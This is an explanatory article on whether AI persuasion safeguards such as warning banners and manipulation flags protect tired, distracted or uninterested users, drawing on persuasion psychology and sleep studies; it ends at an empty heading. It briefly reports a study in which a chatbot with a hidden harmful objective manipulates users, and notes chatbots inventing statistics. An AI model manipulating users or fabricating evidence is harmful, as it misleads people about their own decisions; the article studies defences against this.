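# Do AI persuasion safeguards work for tired, distracted or unmotivated users?

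## Persuasion safeguards and how people process messages

A persuasion safeguard is any measure meant to limit an AI system's unwanted influence on a user's beliefs or choices. Some safeguards are visible, such as a banner warning of mistakes, a label on AI-written text, an estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct, or a prompt to stop and reflect. Others, such as training a model not to manipulate people, are not visible. Visible safeguards protect users who notice them and think about them, but people also consult chatbots when they are tired, distracted, hurried or not much interested in the subject.

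Suppose someone half watching television late at night asks a chatbot whether to move some savings into a particular fund. The reply is fluent and definite, but wrong because it leaves out a large exit fee. Under the text box is a warning like "ChatGPT can make mistakes," which *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), a comparison of a university's chatbot with ChatGPT, records in ChatGPT. The warning is fair, since OpenAI concedes in its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong.

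### From noticing a warning to acting on it

The banner protects this person only if they notice it, understand it as a statement about reliability, and judge that it applies to this answer and not just to chatbots in general. They then have to act on it, by looking for what might be wrong or by checking elsewhere, and what they find has to change their decision. If any step fails, they move their savings just as they would have without the banner.

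Researchers who study product labels and safety signs describe much the same sequence in their Communication–Human Information Processing (C-HIP) model. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) lists the reader's stages as attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, motivation, and behaviour. Any stage can be the bottleneck, according to *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*. This matters for tired people because moderate losses at every step can add up to a severe loss overall. To use invented numbers, if each of the five steps in the savings case has an 80% chance of success once the previous step has succeeded, the whole chain succeeds about 33% of the time. If tiredness cuts each step's chance to 60%, the chain succeeds about 8% of the time.

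Real readers are less orderly than this arithmetic implies. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor adapts the C-HIP model to computer security and cautions that people may skip or repeat steps. Cranor uses the chain as a checklist for finding where a warning failed, and it works well for that.

Noticing a warning is the step most obviously at risk. Wogalter and colleagues report that warnings work best close to the hazard in time and space; in one experiment they review, 98% of participants noticed a warning fixed to the file cabinet they were using. A chatbot's banner usually stays in one place, whatever the answer above it contains. The university chatbot in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* showed its warning about false output only on the login page, even further from the hazard. People also become less likely to notice a warning the more often they see it, although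 Wogalter and colleagues add that a familiar warning can still remind people of what they already know about the danger. Cranor distinguishes active warnings, which interrupt the user's task, from passive ones, which the user can easily ignore. The padlock icon in web browsers is passive, and in an eye-tracking study that Cranor cites, most people never tried to look for it.

People can notice a warning and still misunderstand it. One of the 52 people surveyed about disclaimers in Todkar's *The Transparency Trap* (2026) took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was aware of its limitations, and trusted the information more as a result. One remark in a small survey shows only that this reading is possible. Applying a warning is harder still, because a general statement about mistakes does not point to the missing exit fee. The user has to suspect a problem, look for it and know something about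 how funds charge their customers. Mayhorn and Wogalter, in *Preface to the Special Issue*, count the reader's internal state, along with the surroundings, as part of the context in which a person processes a warning.

### Safeguards that need the user's attention and safeguards that do not

The banner is an attention-dependent safeguard, meaning that it protects users only if they notice, understand and apply it. The same is true of a label stating that an AI wrote a text, or a prompt to reconsider before accepting an answer. DISARM, a more elaborate example, is a chat interface that flags manipulative tactics during a conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested it on 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the flags shifted their beliefs towards that objective 78% less than those who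 did not. Users still have to resist the manipulation themselves, and the designers learned early that they could ask for little effort. In interviews with 12 people who tried a prototype, participants read the tags directly beneath messages but rarely used a side panel with fuller evidence. Many found the panel overwhelming and carried on with the conversation.

A system-side safeguard changes what the AI says or is allowed to do, whatever the user's state. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) lists several candidates, including training on human feedback and classifiers that detect manipulative text. Fixed rules for a model's behaviour are also system-side safeguards. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of rules that neither users nor developers can override, and illustrates them with a request for help making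 a bomb.

The two classes differ in whether the safeguard still protects a user who ignores it. Stated uncertainty is part of the model's output, but it counts as attention-dependent because a sentence such as "I am not sure about the fees" doesn't help someone who skims past it. A filter that blocks a manipulative reply works just as well when the user is exhausted.

That is a strong argument for system-side protection, and security engineers made it long before chatbots. Cranor writes that automated components "don't get tired or bored", and specialists in warnings regard a warning as a last resort for hazards that designers cannot remove. Early antivirus programs asked the user what to do about every virus they found, while later ones quarantined the file by default. But Cranor adds that the software must be likely to make the better decision, and in the savings case it might not be. The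 reply omits a fee by mistake and manipulates no one, so a classifier trained on flattery and false urgency would let it through. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) likewise acknowledges that model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk. Users must therefore still do some of the work of protecting themselves, and how much they can do depends on how people process messages when they are not paying full attention.

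### The elaboration likelihood model

The main theory of how people process persuasive messages is the elaboration likelihood model (ELM). Petty and Cacioppo (1986) presented it in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* to explain contradictory findings in earlier research. For instance, an expert source made messages more persuasive in some experiments, made no difference in others and backfired in a few. They attributed these differences to elaboration, the amount of careful thought a person gives to the content of a message.

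How much a person is likely to elaborate on a message depends on having both motivation and ability. Personal relevance raises motivation, while distraction or a text that is hard to follow lowers ability. Someone who is very motivated but cannot follow the argument may have to rely on signs such as the speaker's credibility. Petty and Cacioppo illustrate the continuum of elaboration by imagining people who hear the Secretary of the Treasury propose a tax reform. At one extreme, a listener goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks his own taxes under the new system. At the other, a listener favours the plan because the Secretary seems credible.

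Petty and Cacioppo call persuasion near the thoughtful end the central route, where people weigh the arguments. Near the other end is the peripheral route, where peripheral cues such as confidence, fluency or apparent expertise can sway people without their weighing the arguments. As motivation or ability falls, cues influence people relatively more and arguments less. The peripheral route can still involve thought, and Petty and Cacioppo compare it to a student who does not know the material and instead reasons about which letter the examiner has used least. Similarly, a chatbot user might think hard about whether a reply sounds professional and not at all about fees.

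The same variable can affect persuasion differently depending on how much people think. Petty and Briñol (2008), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, give the number of arguments as an example. People who think little may just count the arguments, so adding weak ones makes them agree more, while people who weigh each argument notice the weak ones and agree less. The role of a source's credibility also varies. People who think little use it as a shortcut for deciding whether to agree. At moderate levels of thought, it can change how closely people examine a message, since they look more carefully when they doubt the source's trustworthiness. People who think a lot can treat it as evidence and weigh it with the rest.

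The same analysis applies to a banner, which is also part of the persuasion setting. The user may treat it as an argument, one reason among others to discount the reply. It may increase elaboration, since Petty and Cacioppo list forewarning of persuasive intent among the things that affect motivation to think. It may also act as a cue, producing a vague distrust without scrutiny. A banner that works as a cue could protect a distracted person at a glance, which complicates the pessimistic view of safeguards that depend on attention. But it would lower trust in good answers as well as bad ones, and for a reader like Todkar's respondent it would shift trust in the wrong direction.

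Petty and Cacioppo also predict that attitudes formed with little thought will fade sooner, give way more easily to counterarguments and guide behaviour less than attitudes formed by weighing arguments. Someone who scrutinises a message repeatedly draws on what they know about the topic, which ties the new attitude to their other beliefs. Someone who follows a cue may draw on that knowledge only once. The prediction compares people whose attitudes changed equally after the same message, and repeated exposure to a cue can make up some of the difference. This is limited comfort for the person with the savings, because a transfer made that night will already have gone through by the weekend, when their favourable opinion of the fund may well have faded.

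The heuristic-systematic model, which the psychologist Shelly Chaiken introduced in 1980, similarly distinguishes systematic processing of a message's content from heuristic processing by simple rules such as "experts can be trusted", and allows both to happen at once. According to the summary in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), cues about the source also carry more weight in this model when circumstances constrain processing.

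People also differ in need for cognition, a stable tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists measure by questionnaire. It is a source of motivation in the ELM. In a 1998 study that Wogalter and colleagues review, people high in need for cognition judged warnings more important than people low in it did. A user's lack of interest may therefore come from the topic or from temperament, and a safeguard that relies on curiosity will tend to miss some people regardless of the topic or time of day.

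### Three claims about inattentive users

Inattentive users may be easier to persuade, may be persuaded by different things, and may get less help from safeguards. Each of these claims could be true without the others.

The ELM supports the claim that different things persuade tired, distracted or unmotivated users, but it does not imply that these users are easier to persuade. Petty and Briñol explain that distraction lowers persuasion when the arguments are strong, because it disrupts the favourable thoughts those arguments would have prompted, and raises persuasion when the arguments are weak, because it disrupts the objections. A chatbot with a good case might therefore persuade a distracted user less than an attentive one. Neither effect shows how well a warning banner works. Even if a study showed that tired people accept more advice, a warning might still reduce their acceptance as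 much as it does for rested people, or more.

To find out whether safeguards help inattentive users less, researchers have to vary attention and the safeguard in the same experiment. They could randomly assign people to consult a chatbot either undisturbed or while doing a second task and, independently, with or without a banner. They would then measure how far each person's belief moves towards the chatbot's position. A banner's protection is the average shift without it minus the average shift with it. The key quantity is the interaction, which is the protection for attentive users minus the protection for distracted ones. The figures below are invented, in points on a 100-point belief scale.

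| | Shift without banner | Shift with banner | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive users | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Distracted users | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Here the banner's effect is 5 points smaller for distracted users than for attentive ones. But without a banner, distracted users are harder to persuade (8 points versus 10). An experimenter who compared the two groups only without a banner would conclude that distracted people need less protection, and one who tested only attentive users would conclude that the banner works.

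Few experiments with AI systems have varied both the safeguard and how people process messages, so most conclusions about inattentive users are inferred from studies that varied only one. A comparison of people with and without a safeguard, such as the one behind DISARM's 78%, measures protection for participants in whatever state they happened to be in. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) calls for experiments that manipulate whether people process an AI's messages centrally or peripherally. Those experiments would also need to include groups with and without a safeguard to show whether it protects inattentive users.

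With the same number of participants, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of the safeguard's average effect, so detecting an interaction as large as that effect takes about four times as many people. Researchers should decide in advance whether to measure protection in points or percentages. If a banner cuts the shift from 10 to 5 points among attentive users and from 6 to 3 among distracted ones, it protects distracted users less in points but equally in percentage terms.

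The chatbot should give good advice to some participants and bad advice to others. Otherwise, a banner that makes people reject all advice will look like a success. Varying the strength of the chatbot's arguments would test whether the distraction worked, because strong and weak arguments differ less in how much they persuade when people think less. Adding a group with a system-side safeguard would show whether it protects distracted people as well as attentive ones.

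Giving participants a second task simulates only distraction, which reduces their ability to think about a message. Telling them that a decision will not affect them reduces their motivation, and a night of poor sleep may reduce both. A banner that fails for people who cannot concentrate might still work for people who have no reason to, so each condition needs its own comparison with attentive users.

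## What distraction does to persuasion

In several experiments in the 1960s and 1970s, people agreed more with a message when something distracted them from it. One explanation was that distraction kept them from thinking of objections. Another was that listening through a distraction takes effort, which people justify by deciding that the message deserved it. The two explanations predict different results for messages that are hard to object to. Distraction should make these messages more persuasive too if the effort explanation is right, but less persuasive if distraction works by disrupting thought, as in the ELM.

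Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock tested the two explanations against each other in 1976. Students listened to a recorded message while noting where an X flashed on a screen, and the researchers varied how often it flashed. Each student heard arguments that were either easy or hard to counter. Distraction raised agreement when the arguments were easy to counter and lowered it when they were hard to counter. The effort explanation cannot account for that drop, so the result favours the disrupted-thought explanation.

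### Low stakes and the influence of the source

The ELM also predicts that cues gain influence as arguments lose it. The best-known experiments on this point varied how much the topic mattered to people and did not distract anyone, so they are better evidence about uninterested users than about distracted ones.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played recordings to 145 University of Missouri students, supposedly to have them rate the broadcast quality. The recordings argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. The researchers told half of the students that the university might make such changes the following year, and the other half that any changes were ten years away. Separately, they told half that the recording drew on a report by a high-school class,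 and the rest that the report came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor. Each recording contained eight arguments, either all strong or all weak. One strong argument was that falling test scores had recovered at universities that brought in the exam, while a weak one was that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic post.

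Argument quality had a larger effect on students who might face the exam themselves, and the source had a larger effect on those who would not. Students agreed significantly more when the source was the Carnegie Commission rather than the high-school class, but only when the exam was ten years away. The interaction between personal stakes and argument quality was fairly clear (p < 0.02), but the one between stakes and source only just reached significance (p < 0.05).

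The students also rated, on an 11-point scale, how qualified the author was. Attributing the report to the Commission instead of the school class raised this rating from 5.7 to 6.8, but replacing weak arguments with strong ones raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. People evidently infer expertise from what a source says as well as from its credentials, and many chatbot users have little besides the chatbot's answers by which to judge its expertise.

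Two years later Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann repeated the test in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, using a magazine advertisement for an invented product, the Edge disposable razor. The advertisement was the sixth of twelve in a booklet that 160 students read at their own pace. To raise the stakes, the researchers told half the students that they could choose a razor as a free gift and that Edge would soon be on sale in their area. The other half expected to choose a toothpaste and believed that Edge was being tested only on the East Coast. The strong version of the advertisement mentioned a coating that prevented nicks and a handle that did not slip. The weak version mentioned that the razor floated and came in various colours. Either two famous athletes or two ordinary-looking Californians endorsed the razor. The students then rated it from −4 to +4.

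| Endorsers | Low stakes, weak arguments | Low stakes, strong arguments | High stakes, weak arguments | High stakes, strong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary citizens | −0.12 | 0.96 | −1.10 | 1.98 |
| Famous athletes | 1.21 | 1.85 | −1.36 | 1.80 |

Averaged across endorsers, strong arguments scored 3.1 points higher than weak ones among students who expected to choose a razor, and 0.9 points higher among students who did not. Using athletes instead of ordinary citizens as endorsers added 1.1 points among the students who did not expect to choose, but made no significant difference among those who did. Among the students who did not, weak arguments from athletes did at least as well as strong arguments from ordinary citizens.

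The athletes made uninvolved students like the razor more, but they did not make anyone significantly more likely to say they would buy it. Strong arguments increased both liking and stated intent to buy. This fits the ELM's prediction that attitudes based on cues guide behaviour less than attitudes based on arguments. On average, students recalled fewer than two of the five arguments, regardless of the stakes or argument quality. Recall was also unrelated to how much they liked the razor. Asking users afterwards whether they remember a warning is therefore a poor test of whether it affected their judgment.

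Chaiken (1980) had already reported a similar pattern in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, with likability as the cue. In the first of two experiments, students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave two or six arguments for a proposal. Some students expected to discuss the proposal at a later session, while others expected to discuss a different topic. Among students who expected to discuss the proposal, six arguments changed opinions significantly more than two, and likability had no significant effect. Among the others, likability had a significant effect, but the number of arguments did not.

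This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because a significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the groups differ. The likable administrator had an advantage of 1.4 points on a 15-point scale among the less involved students and 0.6 points among the more involved ones. Chaiken tested the differences between the groups directly, and neither was significant (p = 0.24 and 0.25).

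Chaiken's second experiment gave clearer results. It compared one argument from a likable speaker with five from an unlikable one. Students whom the proposal would not affect for years moved 4.7 points towards the likable speaker's position and 2.2 points towards the unlikable speaker's. When the proposal would affect students sooner, the unlikable speaker had a slight lead that could easily be chance. But Petty and colleagues pointed out that students may simply have counted the arguments, so their exam study gave every student eight.

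Chaiken also telephoned the students from the first experiment about ten days later, under the pretext of a campus survey. The opinion change produced by the likable administrator had shrunk from 2.6 points to 1.7 among students who had not expected a discussion, but had not shrunk among those who had.

These experiments provide stronger evidence that low stakes weaken the effect of arguments than that they strengthen the influence of a source. The conclusion that uninterested people benefit less from good reasons is therefore safer than the conclusion that they will follow any expert or celebrity.

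### A simple formula

An invented formula, much cruder than the ELM, shows how these findings fit together. Let e be elaboration on a scale from 0 to 1, Q the quality of the arguments and C the strength of the cue. Then:

attitude change = e × Q + (1 − e) × C

Suppose the cue is favourable, with C = 5. Strong arguments (Q = 12) move an attentive person (e = 0.9) 11.3 points towards the message and a distracted person (e = 0.2) 6.4 points. Weak arguments (Q = −4) move the attentive person 3.1 points away from the message but the distracted person 3.2 points towards it. Distraction therefore makes strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more so, as it did in the 1976 experiment.

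In this formula, distraction makes a message more persuasive whenever its arguments are weaker than its cue, even if the arguments are reasonable. With Q = 3 and C = 5, the attentive person moves 3.2 points and the distracted person moves 4.6. If chatbots reliably sound authoritative, distraction could make many of their mediocre answers more persuasive.

In the formula, a warning's effect also depends on whether it lowers Q or C. A warning that gives users a reason for doubt might lower Q by 3, which would reduce attitude change by 2.7 points for an attentive user but only 0.6 for a distracted one. A warning that only makes the chatbot look less reliable might lower C by 3, which would reduce attitude change by 0.3 points for the attentive user and 2.4 for the distracted one. The second warning would protect distracted users better, but it would also make them 2.4 points less persuaded when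 the chatbot was right.

Elaboration need not fall to zero when people have little reason to think. In the razor experiment, argument quality had about 28% as much effect when the stakes were low as when they were high. If the formula held exactly, elaboration would also have fallen to about 28% of its high-stakes level, so a warning that gives reasons could still have some effect.

### What distracted readers do with arguments

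The formula assumes that cues gain whatever weight arguments lose. Albarracin and Wyer (2001), in *Elaborative and Nonelaborative Processing of a Behavior-Related Communication*, tested arguments together with a cue, mood, while distracting people. They asked 83 students to write to a friend about something that had made them either very happy or very angry. The happy group then drank a cola, and the angry group drank bitter tonic water.

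Next, the students read a newsletter with four strong or four weak arguments for comprehensive exams while a recording of café noise played. For half of them, the recording included a loud conversation in which a male student tried to get to know a female student. Everyone had five minutes and could read the newsletter only once, so that the distracted students could not catch up by rereading. The students later rated their attitude to voting for the exams from −5 to +5.

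In another experiment, Albarracin and Wyer repeated the procedure with 164 students and gave them ten minutes to read. The table shows the differences in attitude that arguments and mood produced.

| | Strong minus weak arguments | Good minus bad mood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, undistracted | 2.61 | −0.73 |
| 5 minutes, distracted | 0.62 | 1.79 |
| 10 minutes, undistracted | 1.05 | −0.28 |
| 10 minutes, distracted | 1.10 | 1.16 |

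When students had five minutes to read, distraction cut the effect of argument quality on their views by about three quarters, and their mood, which has no bearing on the merits of an exam, influenced them instead. Distraction had less effect on a straw vote at the end. Strong arguments raised support for the exams by 51 percentage points among undistracted students and by 38 points among distracted ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

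The students also rated how likely each consequence in the newsletter was. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who had read strong arguments gave ratings about 2.1 points higher than those who had read weak ones, whether or not they had been listening to the conversation. Distracted readers had apparently understood the individual claims and judged them much as other readers did. Albarracin and Wyer conclude that these readers failed later, when combining the claims into an overall view.

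The study's statistical models suggest that the distracted students first formed an attitude from their mood, then adjusted their beliefs about the exam to fit it. This part of the evidence is weaker because the order is inferred from correlations among about 40 people in each condition.

If warnings work the same way, a distracted user could read that a chatbot often leaves out fees, believe it, and still not count it against the fund the chatbot just recommended. A test of whether users noticed and understood the warning would miss this failure, which would come after the comprehension stage of the C-HIP model.

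Albarracin and Wyer also conclude that extra time removed the effect of distraction on how people used the arguments, but their figures support a weaker claim. With ten minutes, distracted students responded to argument quality as much as undistracted students, mostly because the undistracted students responded less than they had with less time. The effect of argument quality fell from 2.61 to 1.05 among undistracted students and rose only from 0.62 to 1.10 among distracted students. Albarracin and Wyer suggest that undistracted readers with extra time relied more on what they already knew about exams and less on the newsletter. That is plausible, but it makes extra time look less like a remedy for distraction.

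Even when students had ten minutes to read, mood still influenced the distracted ones more than the others. This contradicts the formula, in which two groups that respond equally to arguments must have the same e and should therefore respond equally to cues. It is consistent with Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, in which people can weigh arguments and follow a cue at the same time. Irrelevant cues may therefore still influence users who have more time with an answer.

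### What makes an argument strong

All these conclusions about argument quality depend on how researchers choose their arguments. In the exam study, Petty and colleagues took the strong arguments from a pool that had produced mainly favourable thoughts in a pretest, and the weak ones from a pool that had produced mainly counterarguments. Critics object that this is circular, because if researchers define strong arguments as the ones that persuade people who think about them, finding that they persuade such people shows nothing new.

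The objection is right that the pretest practically guaranteed that attentive students would prefer the strong message. But it did not guarantee that the preference would shrink among students with little at stake, or that the source would matter more to them, and the study was testing those two predictions. Still, the ELM does not explain what makes an argument strong, so someone who wants to know whether distraction would make a particular chatbot answer more or less persuasive has to show it to attentive people first and see how they respond.

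"Strong" and "weak" are also relative labels. In a pretest by Albarracin and Wyer, 60% of the thoughts prompted by weak arguments were unfavourable, compared with 46% of those prompted by strong arguments. Strong and weak messages can also differ in more than the quality of their reasoning. The strong recordings in the exam study contained statistics, while the weak ones relied more on quotations and personal opinion. Some students might have taken the presence of numbers as a cue to agree, without evaluating the reasoning.

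Researchers have sometimes had to decide after an experiment whether a feature was a cue or an argument. In a 1980 study of shampoo advertisements, Petty and Cacioppo expected attractive endorsers to matter mainly to students with little interest in the product, but they mattered equally to interested students. Petty and colleagues later suggested that interested students had treated the endorsers' hair as evidence that the shampoo worked, making it an argument for them. This explanation is reasonable, but a theory becomes hard to refute if researchers can relabel a cue as an argument after a prediction fails. For the razor study, they checked in advance that most people considered the endorsers' fame irrelevant to the quality of a razor.

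For AI persuasion, the bigger difficulty is that a pretest measures whether arguments persuade people, not whether they are true. One strong argument for the fictional Edge razor claimed that it gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor in direct tests. Strong arguments like this one most influenced the students who had the greatest reason to think carefully. Petty and colleagues describe thinking on the central route as "not necessarily rational".

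Attention therefore protects people only against faults they can detect. A convincing statistic made up by a chatbot is a strong argument in the sense these experiments use, and a careful reader who cannot check it may believe it more than a distracted one would. Similarly, if the recommendation that left out an exit fee sounds sensible and the user knows nothing about fund charges, closer reading could make the transfer more likely.

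### One route or two

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues reject the idea that there are two routes to persuasion. In their account, known as the unimodel, people persuaded by a message always find a piece of relevant evidence and apply an if-then rule to it. "If an expert recommends the exam, it is probably a good idea" has the same form as "if the exam raises graduates' salaries, it is probably a good idea". People may work through more or less of the evidence, but the process is the same.

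The classic experiments can't easily rule this out because they made the source much easier to use than the arguments. Students in the exam study were told who had written the report before they heard the recording, and then had to follow eight arguments by ear. In the razor advertisement, the athletes appeared in the pictures and the headline, while the arguments were in a list of five statements. Uninvolved students may simply have used whatever took the least effort.

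The disagreement matters for designing safeguards. If all content belongs to the central route, any factual warning should be less persuasive to a distracted user. But if persuasion depends on how easy information is to use, a short and obviously relevant fact, such as "leaving this fund costs 5%", might influence that user as much as a famous name does. To find out, researchers would have to vary ease of use separately from whether the information concerns the source or the content.

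Albarracin and Wyer accept part of the criticism. They agree that people who process less when distracted do not necessarily process differently. But they suspect that if-then rules explain changes in people's beliefs better than changes in their attitudes. They also infer that distracted readers' mood affects their attitude, which then affects their beliefs. If that order held up, it would be a real difference in process. Either way, a long or complicated warning is a poor choice for someone who is not concentrating.

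### Attempts to repeat the findings

The most thorough replications concern need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris gave students from the top and bottom thirds of the need-for-cognition scale either strong or weak arguments for comprehensive exams. Argument quality made a bigger difference to the students who enjoyed thinking. This interaction was large (partial eta squared = 0.17), accounting for 17% of the variation in ratings that other factors in the experiment left unexplained.

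Many Labs 3, a collaboration that repeated ten psychological findings at many sites, tested this one on 2,365 people and found no sign of the interaction (p = 0.72). Participants still rated strong arguments as better than weak ones, so FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

Two things might explain the failure. Many Labs 3 measured need for cognition with six questions, which were less reliable than the full scale. The difference between strong and weak arguments was also much smaller than in 1983, with a partial eta squared of 0.03 compared with 0.59, which left less for need for cognition to influence. But Many Labs 3 found that the interaction was no stronger, and if anything weaker, at sites where the difference between the arguments was larger.

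Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) responded by testing some of the suspected flaws. They ran both a revised procedure and the Many Labs 3 procedure, and the interaction appeared only with the revised one. Members of the Many Labs team then repeated that comparison at nine sites with 1,219 participants. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) reports that the revised procedure produced the interaction again (p < 0.001), although it was much smaller than Luttrell, Petty and Xu had found. The team could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the old one (p = 0.135), but they still recommend using it, with large samples, in future research.

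The interaction is therefore probably real but small. Ebersole and colleagues estimated its f², the ratio of the variation an effect explains to the variation left unexplained, at 0.025. The 1983 result converts to an f² of about 0.2, eight times as large. Part of that gap arises because the 1983 study compared only the top and bottom thirds of a scale, which exaggerates the effect of whatever the scale measures.

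None of these replications distracted anyone or changed what was at stake for them, and a loud conversation may well affect thinking more than ordinary personality differences do. Still, by a standard power calculation, an experiment needs roughly 320 people for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction this small (f² = 0.025). The exam study had 145 participants, the razor study had 160, and the five-minute newsletter experiment had 83, with as few as eight people in some conditions. Significant interactions in experiments this small tend to be overestimates, so researchers who use the classic results to plan a study of distraction and AI safeguards would probably recruit too few people.

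## What tiredness does to judgment and advice-taking

None of the experiments on distraction or low stakes made anyone tired. If tiredness reduces both ability and motivation to think, the ELM predicts that tired people will respond less to arguments and more to cues. But people may be tired from missed sleep, from hours of mental work, or because it is the wrong time of day for them. Researchers have studied these states separately, and the evidence on sleep loss is the strongest. Warning fatigue, in which people stop noticing a message they have seen too often, is a different problem that can affect people who are wide awake.

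Outside the laboratory, the causes of tiredness usually occur together. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*, an article on a radiology news site, reports that 32 radiology fellows reading 10,090 body scans made errors in 2% of their daytime readings and 3% of their night-time ones. A doctor reading scans at 4 a.m. may be short of sleep, many hours into a shift and at a low point in the body's daily rhythm, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

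### Sleep loss and advice from other people

Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, kept 46 students awake for 24 hours and let another 50 sleep normally. Each student then estimated 30 flight distances between European cities. After each guess, they saw an estimate from someone who had supposedly done the task earlier, and could revise their own.

Each student had two of these advisors, apparently drawn at random from 100 people ranked by accuracy. One ranked 52nd, with estimates off by 55% on average, and the other ranked 7th, with estimates off by 16%. The students learned both ranks at the start and saw which advisor gave each piece of advice.

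Researchers measure advice-taking by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. On average, rested students gave the mediocre advisor's advice a weight of 0.22, and sleep-deprived students gave it a weight of 0.34. If a student first guessed 400 km and the advisor said 700 km, a weight of 0.22 would move the student's estimate to 466 km, and a weight of 0.34 would move it to 502 km.

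| | Normal sleep | 24 hours awake |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to mediocre advisor | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Weight given to good advisor | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Fall in error after mediocre advice (percentage points) | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Fall in error after good advice (percentage points) | 19.9 | 26.9 |

Across both advisors, sleep-deprived students moved 43% of the way towards the advice and rested students 34%. The difference was significant for the mediocre advisor (p < 0.001) but not for the good one (p = 0.12). Häusser and colleagues also compared the two differences directly and found that sleep loss had a larger effect with the mediocre advisor (p < 0.01).

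Taking more advice was not obviously a mistake, even if it looks like gullibility. The sleep-deprived students' first guesses were off by 52% on average, so the mediocre advisor was about as accurate as they were. When two independent guesses are equally good, averaging them is usually best, which means giving the advice a weight of about 0.5. Both groups gave the mediocre advisor less weight than that.

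The good advisor helped the sleep-deprived students more than the rested ones (p = 0.03). Their estimates started slightly further from the truth and ended just as close, with a final error of about 23% in both groups. With the mediocre advisor, sleep-deprived students changed their estimates more than rested students did, but their accuracy seems to have improved less, although that difference could be due to chance.

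Häusser and colleagues suggest that sleep-deprived people may lose confidence in their own judgment and deliberately rely on others, or may have less self-control to resist influence. They measured neither confidence nor self-control. Forgetting is another possible explanation, because the weight of advice measures how far an estimate moves but not whether it moves toward the advice. A sleepy student who forgot the first guess and typed in a different number would seem to have taken advice. Such slips would inflate the weight most when people were mostly ignoring the advice, as they were with the mediocre advisor, but would not explain why sleep-deprived students gained more from the good advisor.

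The experiment also gives a rough idea of how well tired people use information about reliability. An advisor's rank is a little like a label stating how accurate a chatbot is. Rested students gave the good advisor 0.25 more weight than the mediocre one, and sleep-deprived students gave it 0.19 more. If the ranks caused these gaps, they had about three quarters as much influence on tired students as on rested ones. But the higher-ranked advisor also gave better estimates, and the students may have responded partly to how plausible the estimates looked.

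On a simple reading of the ELM, the source should have mattered more to the tired students, not less. But this is a weak test of the theory, because the advice was a bare number with no arguments to neglect. Häusser and colleagues expect more directive advice to have a larger effect on sleep-deprived people, but they didn't test this.

### Looks, instructions and risky choices

Tired people may also judge products more by their looks. Engle-Friedman, Mathew and colleagues (2018), in *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue*, compared 20 students who had stayed up all night with 19 who had slept at home. Both groups saw an attractive refrigerator with a bad consumer review and an unattractive one with a good review. The sleep-deprived students rated the unattractive refrigerator's quality at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.2 among the others, and were less inclined to buy it. They were also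 expected to rate the attractive refrigerator higher, but the two groups' ratings of it did not differ significantly. The sleep-deprived students might have trusted appearances more, or they might have skimmed the reviews.

In another task, the instructions told students to answer only the last of four questions. All four were answered by 90% of the sleep-deprived students and 58% of those who had slept (p = 0.03), who had evidently skipped the instructions. Users could miss a warning above a chatbot's answer in the same way. But most of the students who had slept also missed the instructions, so poor placement may be a bigger problem than tiredness.

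Engle-Friedman and colleagues also showed the students a 35-page article and asked how long it would take to read. Sleep-deprived students estimated 129 minutes on average, and the others estimated 77. If checking a source looks like more work to tired people, they may not start, even when they have understood a warning to check it. The students who slept at home averaged less than six hours, which may have narrowed the differences between the groups. But the experiment was small and measured many outcomes, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

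The wider literature on sleep and decisions mostly points the same way. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 2,276 participants. Sixteen found that sleep loss impaired decisions, and six found no significant effect. This tally counts small and large experiments equally and does not show how big the impairment is. Most of the studies used gambling games and other tests of risk-taking, which have little to do with judging someone else's advice.

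One study in the review, more relevant to chatbot advice than the others, found that several nights of short sleep reduced people's ability to combine different pieces of information when judging probabilities, more than a single night without sleep did. Albarracin and Wyer's distracted readers seemed to have a similar difficulty. Short nights are also much more common than sleepless ones, so experiments that keep people up all night may not be the best guide to ordinary users.

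Studies that find no effect should also be read with some caution. Overall scores can hide changes in how people reach their decisions, according to *The impact of sleep loss on decision making*, a review of the field's methods. A tired person might make the same choice as a rested one but consider fewer reasons for it, and the difference would show only when the overlooked reasons mattered.

### Self-control and resistance to persuasion

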